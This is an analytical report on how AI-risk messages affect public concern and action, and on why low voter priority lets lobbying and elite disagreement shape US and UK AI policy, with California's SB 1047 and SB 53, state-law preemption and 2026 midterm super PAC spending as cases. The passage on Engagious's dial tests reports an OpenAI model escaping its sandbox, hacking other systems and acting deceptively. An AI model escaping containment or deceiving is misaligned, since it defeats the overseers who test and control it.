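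The paper also names two groups as especially receptive to messages about everyday harms. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active, heavy users of AI who worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and more affluent, and worry more about society. The researchers identified both groups in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which measured people's concerns and how often they took part in civic action. These groups could reasonably be expected to respond well to the messages about jobs and children, but the researchers did not report results for either group from the message test, which took place four months later.

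Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, and the paper argues openly for mobilizing the public. The authors worry about extinction themselves and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that argument to come last. But they did want support for a strategy built on more immediate harms, and the test provided it.

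### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction might fail.

People might dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about advanced AI, because it is frightening. People avoid thinking about their own death, and according to terror management theory, a reminder of it makes them defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world.

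The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After ten years it will reach 1,024, but someone who expects it to keep growing by 1 each year, as it did in the first, will predict 11. People who think this way may find it unrealistic that AI could improve itself and become dangerous within a few years.

The third is a lack of personal reference. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most parents can easily imagine a child in distress.

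Trippenbach and colleagues assume these explanations without testing them. Their survey recorded which messages people chose but not why, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms apply to AI.

Their results fit the first explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they came third. The researchers suggest that current worries about global security raised that score. That may be true, but a strong tendency to avoid thoughts of death should have lowered it. They also argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, personal reference matters, and people can face a message about mass death if it seems real to them.

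Misjudging exponential growth could explain why some people think extinction is unlikely or far off, but not why people who already think it likely don't act. In The Argument's poll, roughly nine in ten voters who expected AI to cause extinction ranked two other issues above AI.

Lack of personal reference is the explanation that best fits the ranking, since jobs and children are close to most people's lives. But it could also be that people find the messages about jobs more believable, or think a petition could do more about jobs.

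The researchers also cite Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after prominent warnings from scientists, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after the news about Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This suggests that a specific tragedy can make people curious about policy in a way that the scientists' warnings did not. But heavy news coverage, rather than personal reference, could explain the jump, and searching for a topic takes much less commitment than contacting a legislator.

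### What would make Britons act?

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The results appear in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology entrepreneur's post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the lab then measured how willing they were to act. The lab had preregistered the trial by recording its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

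The post reports the results as an index:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

A reader could easily take this to mean that environmental harms moved everyone and extinction moved 14% of people. The scores don't mean that. The post doesn't give the formula, but an index like this usually sets the top theme at 100 and expresses the others as a share of it:

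index = 100 × (effect of the theme / effect of the top theme)

The index shows how the themes' effects compare, but not how large they are. If reading about environmental harms raised people's average willingness to act by 1 point on a seven-point scale, then reading about extinction raised it by 0.14 points, and a campaigner would have good reason to choose the environment. The index would be the same if the increases were only 0.1 and 0.014 points, but then the choice of theme would hardly matter. The index also has no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the 20-point gap between jobs and relationships is larger than chance would produce.

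By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. The gap probably reflects differences in how easy the petitions were to sign and what they asked for. Because the trial's figure covers the whole sample, it doesn't show which message led people to sign, or whether they would have signed without reading anything.

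To answer that, one would need to know how many people signed in each group. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research and charity projects, planned for eight groups. If the lab kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be:

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 430 ) ≈ 0.058, or about 6 percentage points

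Even if 28% had signed after reading about the environment and 24% after reading about extinction, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now or were concerned about others. The lab randomly assigned what people read, not how they felt, so anger may not have caused the action. People who are quick to anger about technology companies may already have been more willing to sign petitions.

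Extinction ranked last in both the British trial and the American message test. This agreement makes the result somewhat more credible, because the two studies used different methods in different countries. It is harder to compare them on which theme works best. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harms, which might have beaten jobs in the United States as well, and the British trial did not cover harm to children, which came second in the American test.

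The post argues that real-world events confirm the survey's results. PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, drew around 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is not a fair test of the two arguments, because attending a protest takes much more effort than signing a petition, and the people in Pennsylvania were trying to influence a single local decision that they could realistically win. A warning about extinction might also draw more people if it came with an equally specific and achievable demand.

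Social Change Lab wants campaigners to use its results, and in its proposal it promised to advise at least two major AI advocacy groups on messaging and strategy. That gives it a reason to find out which messages work, but less reason to favor one over another. It also studies climate activism and has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, so it would be useful to check whether the text on environmental harms was more vivid than the others. The lab warned in its proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilize people in real life.

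### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Warnings about extinction might raise concern about AI even if they do little to get people to act. But some critics think they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but also 1,500 Britons. The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines shown to each group would differ in content but not style.

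Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A 0.28-point shift is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point while the rest did not change. The effect is modest, but participants had read only five headlines.

The results for immediate harms were less consistent. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In the second, they lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

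Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of the 69 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The researchers corrected for this, which is why the drop in the second experiment counts as borderline. Overall, the evidence is against a large distraction effect, but the experiments don't rule out a small one.

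Whatever they had read, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. These ratings measure what people believe about AI's dangers and are only indirect evidence of how worried they are. The researchers, both political scientists at the University of Zurich, also asked about supporting and signing a petition, but the main article doesn't report the results. The article supports the view that campaigners can mention extinction without making people care less about other harms, but it doesn't show that mentioning extinction gets anyone to act. The researchers take no side in it on how campaigners should talk about AI.

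A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 produced a larger change in some people's beliefs. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and afterward the audience asked questions.

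The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely without interference. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times and could be matched. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one answer range, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

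People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 in that group, nine raised their estimate afterward and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The audience was not typical of the public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares. Soares co-wrote the study and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

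The event shows that some people take human extinction more seriously after listening to an hour of discussion about it. If reminders of death always made people reject the message, the newcomers should have taken it less seriously afterward. But people with a strong urge to avoid the subject probably didn't attend.

### Starting with present dangers

Campaigners can combine several themes in one message. Engagious, a message-testing firm, recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moving to emerging problems, then future catastrophes, and finally specific rules. The firm based this on dial tests in July and August 2026, in which small groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

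In the first round, in July, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

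This suggests that some people reject warnings about catastrophe because they don't believe them, and that a real example can persuade them. The Hugging Face incident had not affected the participants personally, so a message with a convincing example may work even without a personal connection. Participants also brought up *The Terminator* and other science fiction. The new script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have made people more comfortable discussing it.

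But Engagious did not test the order itself, which would have required playing the same script to other groups with the future dangers first. Among other changes, the second script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. With so few participants and several changes at once, nobody can say how much the Hugging Face example contributed.

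Participants also heard a pro-AI script, which promised big gains in health, food production and the economy and described AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. They did not believe many of its claims. Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak, so the pro-safety script might have done less well against stronger arguments.

In the first round, participants also supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that is true of the wider public, campaigners may be able to win support for rules that would reduce the danger without persuading people that AI could end humanity. Stronger belief in the danger might still affect whether people act, but the dial tests did not measure action.

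### How long do the effects last?

Most of these researchers measured people's reactions within minutes or hours. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed each person only once, and Kestin and Soares report no later survey of the Harvard audience. A message that raises concern for a few hours may not change how someone votes or whether they join a campaign.

Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months later. By then, the groups that had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. This sample was smaller, with about 750 people in each group, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about five points. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

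Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and could have made people forget a politician's statement about AI. But campaigners always have to compete with other news, and a real campaign would repeat its message many times, which none of these experiments did.

In the same follow-up survey, about half of respondents said they had become politically active on automation or AI, or would in future. For most of them, this meant talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

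## How does low priority affect what governments do?

Few people base their vote on AI policy, so a government loses few votes by ignoring the majority who want AI regulated. In the United States between 2024 and 2026, disagreements among politicians and pressure from organized groups explain most decisions on AI better than public opinion does.

### What political scientists have found

The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was stronger on issues the public considered more important. The main criticism is that researchers can study only the subjects pollsters ask about, and most of those are already in the news. Burstein himself argued in 2006 that this made estimates of the public's influence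 too high.

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995. In his model, the demand for more of a policy is the gap between what people want and what they have:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Public demand for government action should fall when the government does more. Rising demand for AI rules since 2023 could therefore mean that the technology has raised the level of regulation people prefer, while the law has hardly changed. In *Patterns of Representation* (2004), Wlezien found that politicians follow changes in demand more closely on issues that matter more to the public.

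Most of the evidence for the thermostatic model comes from government spending, where "more" and "less" are easy to recognize. The model may work less well for AI, because few voters would notice whether a law on testing AI systems had become stricter. Wlezien argued in 2005 that the usual measure of salience, the "most important problem" question, does not separate how important an issue is from how much of a problem it is at the moment. Someone who thinks AI will matter enormously in ten years might not call it a problem today.

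In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters took no interest, because politicians relied on business for expertise and had no electoral reason to overrule it. Critics reply that business can also win when the public is paying attention, and that companies influence how much attention an issue gets. The theory also works less well when companies disagree with each other, as they do over AI.

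Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which examined 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the views of well-off Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no effect on whether a change happened. Even changes that 80% of the public favored happened only about 43% of the time.

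Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reexamined the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Average citizens may therefore often get what they want, even if this is partly because richer people want it too.

The two groups may differ on AI. In a survey of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that optimism about AI was concentrated among men and better-off people. But optimists can also want regulation, so this doesn't show that the rich oppose it.

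### Why ignoring a majority can be cheap

A legislator who wants to be reelected has to consider how many people would change their vote over an issue, which can be very different from how many hold an opinion on it. In Navigator Research's October poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would vote on the issue:

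66% × 1% = 0.66 points

12% × 10% = 1.2 points

The legislator would gain about half a point by siding with the minority. If the two groups were equally likely to base their votes on AI, the majority would win easily.

Donations and advertisements can influence legislators in the same way as voters who care strongly about an issue. A company that could lose money from a law can pay for advertisements that attack the legislator who supports it on any damaging subject, so the company doesn't need to persuade anyone about AI.

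However, legislators also worry about opinions that voters might form later. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that they try to anticipate which votes a future opponent could use against them. An unpopular vote on AI that does a legislator no harm today could appear in an attack ad after a disaster. This gives a majority some influence even when it treats the issue as a low priority, though less on technical questions that are hard to explain in a 30-second ad. Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in 2026, so most offices probably didn't think the electoral danger was close.

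### Are guns and climate good comparisons?

Gun control is the standard American example of a large majority losing to a smaller, more committed group. In early 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. That April, a proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. Pew had found in January that 23% of people who prioritized gun rights over gun control had given money to a group active on gun policy, compared with 5% of those who prioritized gun control.

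Unequal commitment is only part of the explanation. When Nevada and Maine voted directly on background checks in 2016, Nevada approved them by less than a percentage point and Maine rejected them. The polls had apparently overstated support, perhaps because voters heard opponents' arguments during the campaign. Support for AI rules might shrink in the same way.

An important difference between gun control and AI regulation is that millions of gun owners vote, and many see guns as part of who they are. AI has no equivalent group of voters, since most frequent users also want more regulation. The committed opponents of AI rules are mainly companies and investors, who have a lot of money but few votes. They should therefore be weaker than the gun lobby whenever the public is paying attention.

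On climate change, large majorities of Americans have long supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but few name the environment as their top concern. The House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats passed a major climate law in 2022 that relied on subsidies, which gave companies and states something to gain. Republicans cut back many of those subsidies in 2025.

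Climate policy can impose visible costs on households, and Washington State's voters rejected a carbon tax or fee in both 2016 and 2018. Safety tests for a handful of AI developers would cost most households little directly, which should make them easier to pass. Climate policy also divides the parties much more than AI does. But that division developed over decades, so AI policy may be heading the same way.

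In both cases, a committed local or national minority can outweigh a majority with weaker feelings. On AI, the most committed minority so far may be people who live near proposed data centers, and they want more restriction. On election night in 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But people with strong feelings about a data center near their homes may have no view on testing AI models.

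### California's two safety bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic risks. The American Prospect reports an initial vote of 41 to 9 in the Assembly, and an earlier version had passed the Senate by 32 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, even though most polls that gave arguments from both sides also found more support than opposition.

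The opponents were well organized. Google wrote letters against the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. The startup investor Y Combinator formally lobbied in California for the first time. Eight California Democrats in Congress then asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it the next day.

The American Prospect calculates that three of the eight had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies that belong to groups that opposed the bill. That figure includes donations from employees. The three represent parts of Silicon Valley, where many of those employees live, so the donations are weak evidence that money changed their position.

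Experts and companies were also divided. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li, another leading researcher, opposed it. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Elon Musk endorsed it. Newsom objected that the bill targeted models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

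The public favored the bill, so public opinion can't explain Newsom's veto. Lobbying and elite disagreement are both plausible explanations, but they are hard to separate because the lobbyists used the experts' objections. The issue's low priority among voters explains why Newsom could choose freely. Even in one of the AI Policy Institute's favorable polls, nearly half of voters said a representative's support for the bill would not affect their vote.

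A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's rules on liability for catastrophes. Between the two bills, Newsom had asked for advice from an expert panel co-led by Li, which recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

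SB 53 most likely fared differently from SB 1047 because it required less of companies and had the support of experts Newsom had chosen himself. California voters had not suddenly started to care about AI. Majority public support may have given Wiener a reason to try again, but it didn't determine the contents of the law, which left out the SB 1047 liability rules that some poll respondents had supported.

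### The fight over preemption

The industry's main goal in Washington has been to have federal law preempt state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Some members, including the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said they hadn't known the ban was in the bill when they voted for it. This is a good example of Culpepper's quiet politics, since even some lawmakers weren't paying attention.

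A Common Sense Media poll released that month found that 59% of voters opposed putting the ban in the budget bill. Republican voters opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the ban, and some of its other questions were loaded. Even so, these results suggest that Republican senators had little to fear from their own voters if they rejected the ban.

On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, though the outcome was less certain than it looks from the margin. Until the night before, Senator Ted Cruz had been negotiating a shorter, five-year version with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians. When she withdrew her support, the ban could no longer pass, and Cruz voted with the majority.

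Public opinion probably changed little between the House vote in May and the Senate vote in July, but in that time Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's groups noticed the ban and objected. The split among Republicans therefore seems to have been decisive, though public opinion probably made it safer for senators to side with the states. A poll showing strong support for the ban might have changed some senators' votes.

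In November, Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The annual defense bill seemed like a possible way to pass this preemption, but Congress passed the bill without it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't need a vote in Congress, but it couldn't cancel those laws.

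Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in the House in June 2026, and that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development while requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected.

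The polls gave legislators little guidance on the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Most Americans want more rules, and more favor federal than state leadership, but many are unsure who should lead. Someone with those views could support the draft for its audits or oppose it for blocking state laws. Disagreement between politicians and organized groups explains the draft's reception much better than public opinion does.

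Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to passing a law. Democrats then won control of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump can veto any bill it passes, and overriding a veto would require many Republican votes.

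### What did AI money buy in the midterms?

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules. It received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

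The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred it from spending the money on elections.

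AI-related super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of this went to the primaries, where Sledge found that the two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million. That included $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

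The following table shows five of the races, with figures from Sataua.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro–data center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
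| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

These results don't show that voters punished the industry for opposing regulation. In Florida, the candidate backed by Leading the Future beat the one backed by Public First, even though Public First spent more than three times as much. Republicans lost many close races in 2026, so a super PAC that supported them would have done badly whatever its views on AI. Stan reports that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in New York, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat wasn't a vote against regulation either.

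Overall win rates are even less informative, because a group can achieve a high one by backing favorites. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by then had won their primaries, and that Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

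Campaign spending can still influence lawmakers even when it doesn't change who wins. If a legislator thinks an AI bill could bring $8 million in attack ads, she may decide not to write it. White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence comes from this fear. In 2024, Fairshake took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, but in 2026 he won back a Senate seat despite $64 million in spending against him. Lawmakers may fear AI money less after these results, although Leading the Future still has more than $20 million left.

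### Did the advertisements mention AI?

Many ads from AI-funded groups never mentioned AI. Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks, Leading the Future and Public First Action, adapted their ads to their target voters. One ad funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First Action ran similar ads for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that the Gober ad did not mention AI.

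The groups may have avoided AI in their ads because few people vote on it, so an ad about something else wins more votes. That would make sense if they wanted friendly legislators more than a public debate. This explanation is simpler than the one critics might give, that the groups were hiding an unpopular cause. The critics could be right about Leading the Future, but Public First's ads avoided the subject too, and its position is popular.

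Democratic campaigns were more willing to talk about technology. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with Democratic ads on "tech accountability". The ads cost around $60 million in total. It counted only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and "tech accountability" covers much more than AI regulation. The most common ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption.

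Some ads addressed AI more directly. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) describes $2.5 million in ads against two senators by a group called Tomorrow Together. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that another $4 million went to ads in four competitive House races to test whether anxiety about AI moves voters. The election results can't show whether the ads worked without a comparison group of similar voters who didn't see them.

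Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have chosen this message without testing it first. Their choice is reasonable evidence that Democratic strategists thought the message would help, but the campaigns share consultants and polls, so the decisions in the 136 races weren't independent. The $60 million is also only about half a percent of the more than $11 billion that Koltai says super PACs spent on political advertising. Candidates seem to have treated AI as a useful example of problems that voters already cared about.

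### Do officials agree with the public?

Governments might fail to regulate AI because officials disagree with the public about it, however much priority the public gives it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* by surveying elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error for a change between two random samples of that size is about six points, so chance can't explain the 18-point rise.

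ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Hatz and colleagues think its release may have caused the increase in support. Support grew from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. A 16-point gap is within the range of party gaps in most recent polls of the public.

The officials also supported specific rules, including stricter data privacy (80%) and regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). They opposed a universal basic income by 58% to 24%. Their views on whether to regulate AI in general therefore seem close to the public's, so disagreement is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But most local officials have no power over the companies that build the largest models. In 2023, 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress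 hear from many more lobbyists and may have different views.

Lawmakers can also misjudge what the public wants. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate their constituents' opinions on several policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Most estimates were poor, and staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information gave more skewed ones. Staff can easily find polls on AI, but they also have to judge which ones to believe.

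### Can low salience help?

Some observers of Congress think lawmakers cooperate more easily when voters aren't watching. A compromise on a prominent issue can look like a victory for the other party, so each side has a reason to refuse. When an issue gets little attention, experts and committee members can work out the details without much pressure from party leaders. SB 53 partly fits this view, because a panel of experts helped turn a bitter dispute into a law that the governor would sign.

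More attention could also divide the public along party lines. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that once an issue becomes polarized, people tend to follow their party's politicians and rely less on the arguments. In Navigator's polls, the gap between the parties on regulation widened during 2026 as AI became a higher priority for voters. Annenberg's polls did not show the gap widening, so it is too early to say that more attention is polarizing the issue.

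The quiet approach also has a risk, because the experts may come from the industry. In Hatz and colleagues' survey, 52% of local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Officials like these need outside advice, and AI companies have more staff and money to provide it than most critics do. Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that a company's advice can favor regulation, but companies can also support mild rules to avoid stricter ones.

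Rules that few people notice are also easy to repeal. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Polls at the time showed large majorities for regulating AI, but few voters probably knew the order existed.

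## What coalitions could form around AI policy?

The broadest coalitions on AI so far have formed to stop something, whether a local data center, a federal ban on state AI laws or the development of superintelligence. Opponents of data centers have won most often, but their victories have mainly changed rules on land, electricity and water rather than on how companies build or test AI models.

### Four strategies

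Campaigners for stricter AI rules disagree about which dangers to talk about and whom to persuade.

Trippenbach and colleagues favor leading with present harms, such as lost jobs and danger to children, which did best in their message test. Tragedies involving children have also led to laws. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of self-harm material on social media, helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. California passed the first state law on companion chatbots in 2025, after several teenagers died by suicide. But neither law requires companies to check whether their most advanced models could cause a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to also create "policy demand" for structural measures, but so far that is a prediction.

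Nate Soares and the protest group PauseAI would rather tell the public plainly that AI could kill everyone. One argument is that people support rules that fit the danger they have in mind. A voter worried about jobs might be content with money for retraining, which would do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. Plain warnings have also reached governments before. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Six months later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a British summit that AI could do catastrophic harm. But those warnings came from famous experts and were aimed at leaders. Extinction came last in both tests of messages to the public, and most voters who expect it still rank other issues higher.

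ControlAI, a British campaign group, talks directly to legislators about extinction. A team of three persuaded more than 100 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, from several parties, to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a lot for such a small team, and it didn't depend on voters caring about AI. But legislators risk very little by signing a statement. Even if all the signatories sat at Westminster, 100 would be well under a tenth of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses. Ministers largely control which bills get time in Parliament, and they lose little by waiting if voters aren't pressing them. The government's promised AI bill had stalled by mid-2026.

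Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that people with different fears should unite behind specific policies. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. A parent worried about chatbots and a scientist worried about extinction could both want AI companies to publish their safety tests. Dial tests by Engagious support this approach, since participants backed specific safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But when legislators negotiate the details, the partners may fight over which clauses to give up, because a test for whether a model can help build biological weapons doesn't protect anyone's job.

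Campaigners can combine these strategies to some extent. One group can discuss extinction with members of the House of Lords while another talks to parents about chatbots. The message tests measured the public's reactions, so they are poor evidence of what persuades legislators.

### Data centers on the ballot

Data centers are a good test of how far a concrete, local issue can mobilize people. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, 2026. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

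Other counts differ slightly. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives 40 wins out of 41, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two losses among 41 measures.

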